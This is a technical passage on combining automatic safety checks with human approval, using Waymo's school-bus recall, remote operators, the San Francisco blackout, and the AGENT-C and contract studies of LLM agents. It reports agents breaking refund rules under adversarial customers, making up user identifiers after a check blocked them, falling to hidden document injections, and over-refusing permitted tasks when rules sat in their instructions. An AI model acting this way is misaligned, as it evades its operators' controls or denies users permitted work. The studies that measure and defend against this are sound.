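A recall shows how two sensible rules can conflict on public roads. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such a bus and then drove past it while children might still have been crossing.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, that its cars had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

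The features for priority vehicles already existed and had not caused this problem before. The new prediction method changed when the software applied the label "blocking a priority vehicle", and the wrong label made two rules conflict. Engineers who had reviewed only the rules would have found nothing new. Waymo's correction in effect ranked waiting for the bus above keeping out of its way.

A separate check with the rule "once stopped for a school bus, stay stopped until its signals are off" might well have prevented these violations. The cars had already recognised the bus, so the check would have had the label it needed. But it would have held a car in place when an ambulance needed to get through, unless the rule included an exception for that.

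Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. The company installed new software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded that the safety driver behind the wheel had failed to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

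The automatic checks failed too. Uber's software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to reduce false alarms, and it had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. These choices prevented unnecessary stops but left the driver as the only dependable check.

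The crash shows that Uber's arrangement had no second check for when a safety driver looked away. A single crash can't show how often drivers do this, but the experiments on long, uneventful monitoring suggest that it should be expected.

### Remote staff

Robotaxis carry no safety driver, so their operators employ remote staff whom the car can contact for guidance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on answers that seven American companies gave in early 2026. At most of these companies, remote staff can't steer, brake or accelerate the car, but Tesla's can drive it at up to 10 mph.

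The companies use these people in different ways. Aurora's driverless trucks ask for advice in unusual situations such as a road closure. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Letters published with Interiano's describe arrangements closer to approval. May Mobility staff can approve a choice that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. A Motional car stops and sends a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace.

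In all three arrangements, the vehicle checks the person's answer against its own perception of the road and may reject it. All seven companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's report contains no figures for how often a vehicle has done so, and no company would disclose how often its staff intervene.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These shares don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. It would have fallen by almost 90% if all other kinds of request stayed equally common, but it could also have stayed the same if those requests became about nine times as common.

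Waymo gives the clearest staffing figures. On 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). These figures are already old. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September, compared with 400,000 in all of Waymo's cities in February.

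The February figures imply a limit on how much human attention each ride can get. At 400,000 rides a week, there are about 2,400 an hour on average, and 70 agents have 4,200 minutes between them in that hour. That is at most 1.8 minutes per ride, even if every agent works without a pause and none is dealing with a collision. The agents can therefore answer occasional questions, but they can't supervise the driving. Waymo says that they don't continuously monitor the cars.

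Senator Markey's office is also concerned about transmission delays. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 20 m/s, a car travels 5 metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a great deal if remote staff were steering. When the car is stopped and waiting for advice, the person's thinking time matters far more than the delay, since the volunteers who judged software agents' requests typically needed many seconds for each.

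May Mobility's agents work shifts of less than eight hours and must take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with lunch and additional breaks. Neither letter includes error rates, so we can't tell whether the longer shifts lead to more mistakes.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote agent to confirm its choice.

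The blackout caused many cars to send requests at about the same time. The backlog left some cars waiting a long time for an answer, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over and park.

One agent for every 43 cars is enough only if the cars need help at different times. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked during smaller outages. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem either, because each request was reasonable by itself.

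The fallback was part of the problem too, because some of these cars appeared to wait in junctions or traffic lanes for their answers. Under the industry's classification, a "level 4" car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith thinks that "level 3" is arguably the better description if a car simply pauses in a lane where a human driver wouldn't.

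Smith, a law scholar, also offers some possible causes, which he labels speculation. The cars may have lost their wireless connection, or they may have rejected every suggestion the agents made. Waymo may also have had a poor system for prioritizing requests, which mattered because some robotaxis were blocking others. Waymo's later account supports the idea that there was a backlog but doesn't explain how the company handled the queue.

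Waymo decided to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The change should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. Waymo hasn't published how many of the 7,000 crossings needed a confirmation, or how often an agent stopped a bad crossing. Without these numbers, nobody outside the company can judge whether the confirmations prevented any accidents or only caused delays.

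### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented mistake by a remote approver happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video.

At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and nobody was hurt.

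The car had already stopped correctly when it asked the agent for advice, so the agent could only keep it there or release it. An agent in this position is there to correct false blocks, but every wrong "No" turns a correct stop into a violation. Waymo's cars can reject advice, but this one didn't, so Senator Markey's office doubts the companies' assurance that dangerous advice does no harm. The car had asked because it was uncertain, so it may not have had a confident enough assessment to reject the answer.

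In the report, the senator asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the agent worked in Michigan and a picture a second or two old would probably still have shown the flashing lights. The agent may have misread the image, had a poor view or answered out of habit. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its account.

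Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, which suggests that the agent's mistake was an ordinary one. One street on one morning is too little evidence to show whether people are better or worse than Waymo's cars at stopping for school buses.

### Violations after the software fix

The Austin incident happened eight weeks after Waymo finished installing its new software. The fix was for cases where cars drove on because the software classified them as blocking a priority vehicle, so it couldn't have prevented a person from giving a wrong answer.

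Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. The regulator is investigating whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The share of those incidents that involved a remote agent is not yet known. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March.

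Counts of Waymo's school bus incidents differ by source. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools documented six. Waymo's recall report mentions 12 citations. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from the Austin district and keeps the total number of incidents confidential. All of these counts omit violations that no camera records or that nobody reports.

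The 19 violations were enough to justify action. Before the recall, Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as a letter citing the violations had requested. But the violations alone don't give an error rate, which also requires the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus. The cars in Austin failed one time in ten if they met 190 such buses, but one time in a thousand if they met 19,000.

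Waymo evidently has better figures, but its recall report does not give them. According to the report, Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses, and its safety board compared the problem with the rate at which human drivers do so.

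## Combining shields with human approval

Waymo's car in Austin had already stopped correctly when a remote agent's wrong answer released it, so a system with two checks also needs a rule for which one prevails. Engineers have four main ways to combine a shield with a person:

| Arrangement | Who prevails in a conflict | What remains of the shield's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The shield removes unsafe actions, and a person decides about the rest | Whichever check blocks | All of it, if a safe action is left after the person refuses |
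| A person may override the shield | The person | Nothing, from the override until the system is back in the winning region |
| The shield also checks the person's commands | The shield | All of it |
| A person approves the rules or the plan beforehand | The shield, while the system runs | All of it, but only for the rules the person approved |

### Refusals and overrides

An operator can weaken a shield even if they can only refuse actions. When the water tank is down to 1 litre, opening the valve is the only safe action, and the tank could run dry if the operator refuses it. Engineers can skip the approval when only one safe action is left, or include the operator's refusals in the environment model. If an operator can delay opening the valve by at most ten seconds, the shield has to propose opening it at 11 litres instead of 1, because up to 10 litres could flow out in that time.

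An override weakens the proof more. Suppose the operator opens the valve at 95 litres against the shield's decision. A second later, the tank may hold 97 litres while the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and that state is outside the winning region. But an override also lets the operator correct a false block, for example when they know the building is using a lot of water. Engineers can limit the risk by ranking the rules and letting the operator override only the less important ones, such as the three-second rule.

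Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, let a person overrule the automatic check at any time. Their program, RAIL, computes a risk score from three signals: how far the car strays from its planned curve, how soon it could collide, and how unusual its laser scanner's readings are. Above a threshold, RAIL mixes the policy's action a with a shield's action ã:

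u = (1 − α) · a + α · ã,

where α rises with the risk. These shields come with no proof, and mixing could undo one. If the policy steers 10° left around an obstacle and the shield steers 10° right, an equal mixture drives straight into it. The Guardrails filter on the X-62A avoids this problem because only its fallback acts at the edge of the safe region.

The risk score is 1 − Π(1 − wᵢrᵢ), where each signal rᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights, an imminent collision alone raises the score to only 0.33, which would not reach a higher threshold.

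Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL in simulation against two kinds of attack. The vehicle still collided with something or left the road in 34% of attacks that used false steering and throttle commands, and in 11% of those that used phantom obstacles. RAIL also learns which shield to use, and it counts a choice as successful if no human takeover follows, so if an inattentive supervisor never took over, it would count every choice as successful.

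### When the shield limits the person too

If the shield also checks human commands, the person is another source of proposals, like the learned policy, and the proof still holds. Robotaxis that can reject a remote agent's advice follow this pattern, though without a formal proof.

The drawback is that nobody can override a bad rule. In the mine, a supervisor who sees a mechanic's hand in the pump could order the pump to stay off, but the shield would start it anyway because the water is high. Preventing this takes an emergency switch outside the shield's control, and pressing that switch overrides the shield. So it makes sense to limit people this way only where the rules are much more reliable than the people.

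Approving rules or plans beforehand takes the least human time. It also seems to suit people better, because Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. An approved plan can serve as a specification. A program allows the steps in the plan and asks the person about any others, so it still needs a way to reach the person when something unexpected happens.

### Ordering rules for software agents

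Software agents are a good test of these arrangements because they act through tool calls, which are requests to other programs. A customer-service agent might call one tool to look up an order and another to issue a refund. Some of its rules concern the sequence of calls, such as a requirement to identify the customer before looking up their order.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents AGENT-C, a program that enforces such rules. Its rule for opening an order requires an earlier call that looked up the customer. That call must have succeeded, the order must exist, and it must belong to the customer found. The program keeps a log of all calls and their results, and handles each new call as follows:

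1. The language model proposes a call.
2. AGENT-C looks up any facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. A solver checks whether the log, with the new call added, can still be continued in a way that satisfies every rule.
4. If it can, the call goes ahead. If not, AGENT-C discards the call and has the model generate another.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, AGENT-C logs a harmless error message, which the model reads before it tries again.

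In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund even though its instructions prohibited it. With AGENT-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human employee. It did the same with some customers who wanted access to other people's orders or reservations.

In this arrangement, the shield acts first and people decide the remaining cases. However, the proof covers only the refusal. The language model's output determines whether the case goes to an employee, and AGENT-C doesn't check what the employee does next, so a persuasive customer might still get the refund.

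AGENT-C can also require human approval as one of its rules. Before the agent cancels an order, the log must contain an entry confirming that the user approved cancelling that order. But the agent makes this entry itself by calling a tool, so the solver can verify that the log contains an approval but not that the user gave one. It would be safer if the entry came directly from a button the user presses.

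### What AGENT-C achieved

The tests used 165 ordinary customer-service tasks and 34 in which the customer tried to make the agent break a rule. The table shows how often the agent followed all the rules:

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | GPT-5 alone | Either model with AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 ordinary retail tasks | 93% | 92% | 100% |
| 50 ordinary airline tasks | 70% | 71% | 100% |
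| 17 adversarial retail tasks | 24% | 71% | 100% |
| 17 adversarial airline tasks | 47% | 78% | 100% |
| All 199 tasks | 77.4% | 83.7% | 100% |

Both models are more than a year old. Each followed the rules about 86% of the time on the ordinary tasks, so the gap between their totals comes from the adversarial tasks.

The 100% is what the proof predicts, since AGENT-C enforces the same policies that the researchers used for scoring. It confirms that the program works but doesn't measure harms that the policies omit. The share of tasks completed correctly and within the rules is more informative. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on airline tasks. For GPT-5, it rose from 71.0% to 73.6% on retail tasks and from 38.0% to 42.8% on airline tasks. The check therefore didn't hinder the models, but more than half of the airline tasks still failed.

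This result is much better than in the study where agents made up user identifiers after a check blocked them and few tasks ended both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues attribute AGENT-C's gain to its producing a permitted call in place of the forbidden one. They also warn that the evidence in this field is thin. They rate seven of its nine main claims at the lowest level of certainty, which means that further studies will probably produce quite different figures.

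### Why tool calls suit such rules

A program can recognise a tool call from its name and exact arguments, without a camera or a classifier. The log records everything the agent has done, and AGENT-C's solver can query a database for other facts, such as who owns an order. A drone's shield, by contrast, has to estimate where the drone is.

The environment also stays paused while AGENT-C checks a call. With one open model, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with AGENT-C and 333 without it, and the solver may spend up to two minutes on a single call. Such delays are tolerable in customer service but would make the method useless in a car.

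Refusing a call is usually safe as well. If a rule says that one call must come before another, the agent can always obey it by not making the later call. Safe refusal matters because the solver checks only that some continuation satisfies the rules, whereas a winning region requires a strategy that works whatever the environment does. Suppose a rule says that the agent must close every file it opens. The solver allows the agent to open a file because the agent could close it later, even though the closing call might fail.

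AGENT-C also assumes that nothing else changes the data between the check and the call. If an employee changes an order's payment method in that moment, the refund could go to the wrong account.

### Contracts that say when to involve a person

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) expresses the rules as contracts. Each has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour, both written in a version of LTL for finite runs. One example requires approval before a refund and limits the refund to $42. If the agent proposes $50, the program blocks it even though a person has approved a refund, so the contract also limits the approver.

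Each contract also specifies what happens after a violation. The program can block the call, replace it with a safe alternative or refer it to a person. Engineers can therefore decide for each rule whether human judgement would help, as it might with an unusually large refund but not with a missing login.

A contract can also require something after an action, such as a confirmation message after every refund. This requirement stays pending until the agent sends the message. If it is still pending when the session ends, the program reminds the agent, and it records a violation if the agent still doesn't send the message.

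A language model drafts the contracts, and the program translates them back into plain English for people to review. The program also reports the smallest sets of rules that contradict each other. This helps reviewers find mistakes that a solver can detect, but they still have to notice rules that are too weak, which people do badly.

Xiao and colleagues tested the contracts on tasks from seven kinds of customer service, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

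| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

The agent with the rules in its instructions refused many tasks that the rules allowed, especially when there were many rules. When it used a smaller model, its block rate fell from 94% to 45%, while the contracts still blocked 98%.

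However, the contracts flagged only 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models. Xiao and colleagues found that almost all of the misses came from rules missing from the contracts rather than from misread calls. In another test, attackers hid instructions in documents that the agent read. Of the attacks that succeeded despite the contracts, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these appeared only in the agent's written reply, which a rule about tool calls can't check.

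An approval step is also useless if the agent can get around it. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a program that examines an agent's workflow before anyone runs it. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed a policy on where human approval is required. The check takes less than a second even for large workflows, but it works only if the possible steps are known in advance.

### Deciding when to ask

A shield can refer a case to a person when an observation contradicts its model, because its proof no longer applies there. This check can't detect an ambiguous instruction. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal.

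KnowNo has a language model list four possible next steps for a robot, adds "an option not listed here", and takes the model's confidence in each. Because these confidences may be badly wrong, KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that selects a set of options containing the right one with a chosen probability 1 − ε. The robot carries out the option if the set has only one, and asks a person to choose if it has more.

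The method needs example scenarios with known answers, and Ren and colleagues use 400. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer. For ε = 0.1, the program takes the 361st-lowest score, because 401 × 0.9 is 360.9, which rounds up to 361, and calls it q. The set then includes every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.8, the limit is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both are in the set and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, only that bowl is in the set and the robot goes ahead.

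If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 ranks. The score is therefore no higher than q with a probability of at least 361/401, or just over 90%, and when it is, the set contains the right option. This holds however poor the model is, because a poor model only leads to larger sets and more questions.

An unlucky collection of examples could still set the limit too high. With 400 examples, Ren and colleagues therefore aim for about 93% instead of 90%, so that they can be 99% confident their particular collection is good enough. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by the step at which the model was least confident in the right answer. In their experiments, the robot needed 10% to 24% less help than with other methods.

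### What the guarantee assumes about the answer

The proof assumes that the person always picks the right option if the robot offers it, and otherwise stops the robot. If people make mistakes, their errors add to ε. Suppose the robot asks in 40% of scenarios and the person answers 10% of those questions wrongly. That adds failures in 4% of scenarios, so the guaranteed success rate falls from 90% to 86%.

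All failures also count equally toward the 10% that the guarantee permits, whether the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave or the plastic one on the wrong shelf. These failures include cases in which the set contains a single wrong option and the robot acts without asking.

A shield can help here by removing options that break a rule, such as "no metal in the microwave", before the robot decides whether to ask. If the rule never excludes the right option, the set still contains that option as often as before. In the example, only the plastic bowl would be left, so the robot wouldn't need to ask.

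KnowNo chooses among a few options described in words, but many robot policies produce motor commands directly. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) point out that such a policy's errors often build up gradually rather than appearing as one wrong choice. They trained a small classifier to track the policy's uncertainty over time and request help. On a real robot arm, the classifier requested help at 47% of steps in failed runs and 4.7% in successful ones, compared with 12% and 3.1% for a threshold set by conformal prediction. The classifier was clearly better at recognising trouble, but an expert had to label every step of its training data, and it comes with no guarantee.

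Conformal prediction's guarantee can fail outside the laboratory. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold for working robots, because their data are correlated over time and drift as hardware wears and operators change their habits. Its method also sets the alarm threshold from successful runs only, which limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that changing the control policy can also invalidate the guarantee, because the new policy leads to different situations. KnowNo's threshold may therefore need a new set of examples after retraining, whereas a shield's proof still holds.

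### How many people it takes

Suppose a company runs 300 vehicles, each vehicle sends one help request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Answering them all takes 300 × 30 = 9,000 seconds of work per hour, enough to keep 2.5 people busy.

Three people would not be enough in practice, because requests don't arrive evenly. If requests arrive at random and answering times vary widely around 30 seconds, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 42 seconds with three people on duty and less than 2 seconds with five. The company might employ ten to be safe.

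If a power cut or a snowstorm raises the rate to 20 requests per vehicle per hour, the fleet sends 6,000 requests an hour, or 100 a minute. Answering them all would take 50 people. Ten people can answer 20 a minute, so the backlog grows by 80 requests a minute.

The queue can't grow at that rate for long if each vehicle stops until it gets an answer, because a waiting vehicle sends no new requests. A vehicle that sends 20 requests an hour drives for an average of three minutes between them. The queue stops growing when 60 vehicles are still driving, because together they send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the approvers can answer. The other 240 vehicles are waiting, and each request takes 240/20 = 12 minutes to be answered. Once conditions return to normal, the queue still takes about 14 minutes to clear.

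Ten people can handle four requests per vehicle per hour, so in the storm the vehicles would have to decide four out of five cases themselves. Another solution is to answer many requests at once. If 200 vehicles are waiting at dark traffic signals, one person could approve a rule for all of them, such as treating each junction as a four-way stop, instead of approving each action separately. A mistake would then affect 200 vehicles instead of one.

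A shield can reduce the number of approval requests only if it resolves cases that would otherwise go to a person. A cautious shield that refers every false block to staff adds requests, probably most often in unusual conditions, when its model is least accurate.

### When no answer comes

Any system that waits for a person needs a safe fallback action, and a shield can calculate when that action must begin. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s detects an unclear object 100 metres ahead and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it can wait (100 − 12.5)/10 = 8.75 seconds for an answer before it must brake. If answers take 30 seconds, it has to send the request at least 312.5 metres from the object to avoid braking while it waits. If an answer arrives late, the shield has to check it again.

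The fallback must be safe for as long as the human approver could take to answer. Stopping in a junction may be acceptable for five seconds but not for 12 minutes, so a vehicle that may need help with a junction should ask before it enters. If nobody answers in time, it should be able to park or take another route without permission.

For software agents, doing nothing is usually a good fallback, but not halfway through a task. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and then asks for permission to book a more expensive one, the customer may have no flight by the time someone answers. An ordering rule can prevent this by requiring approval of the new booking before the agent cancels the old one.
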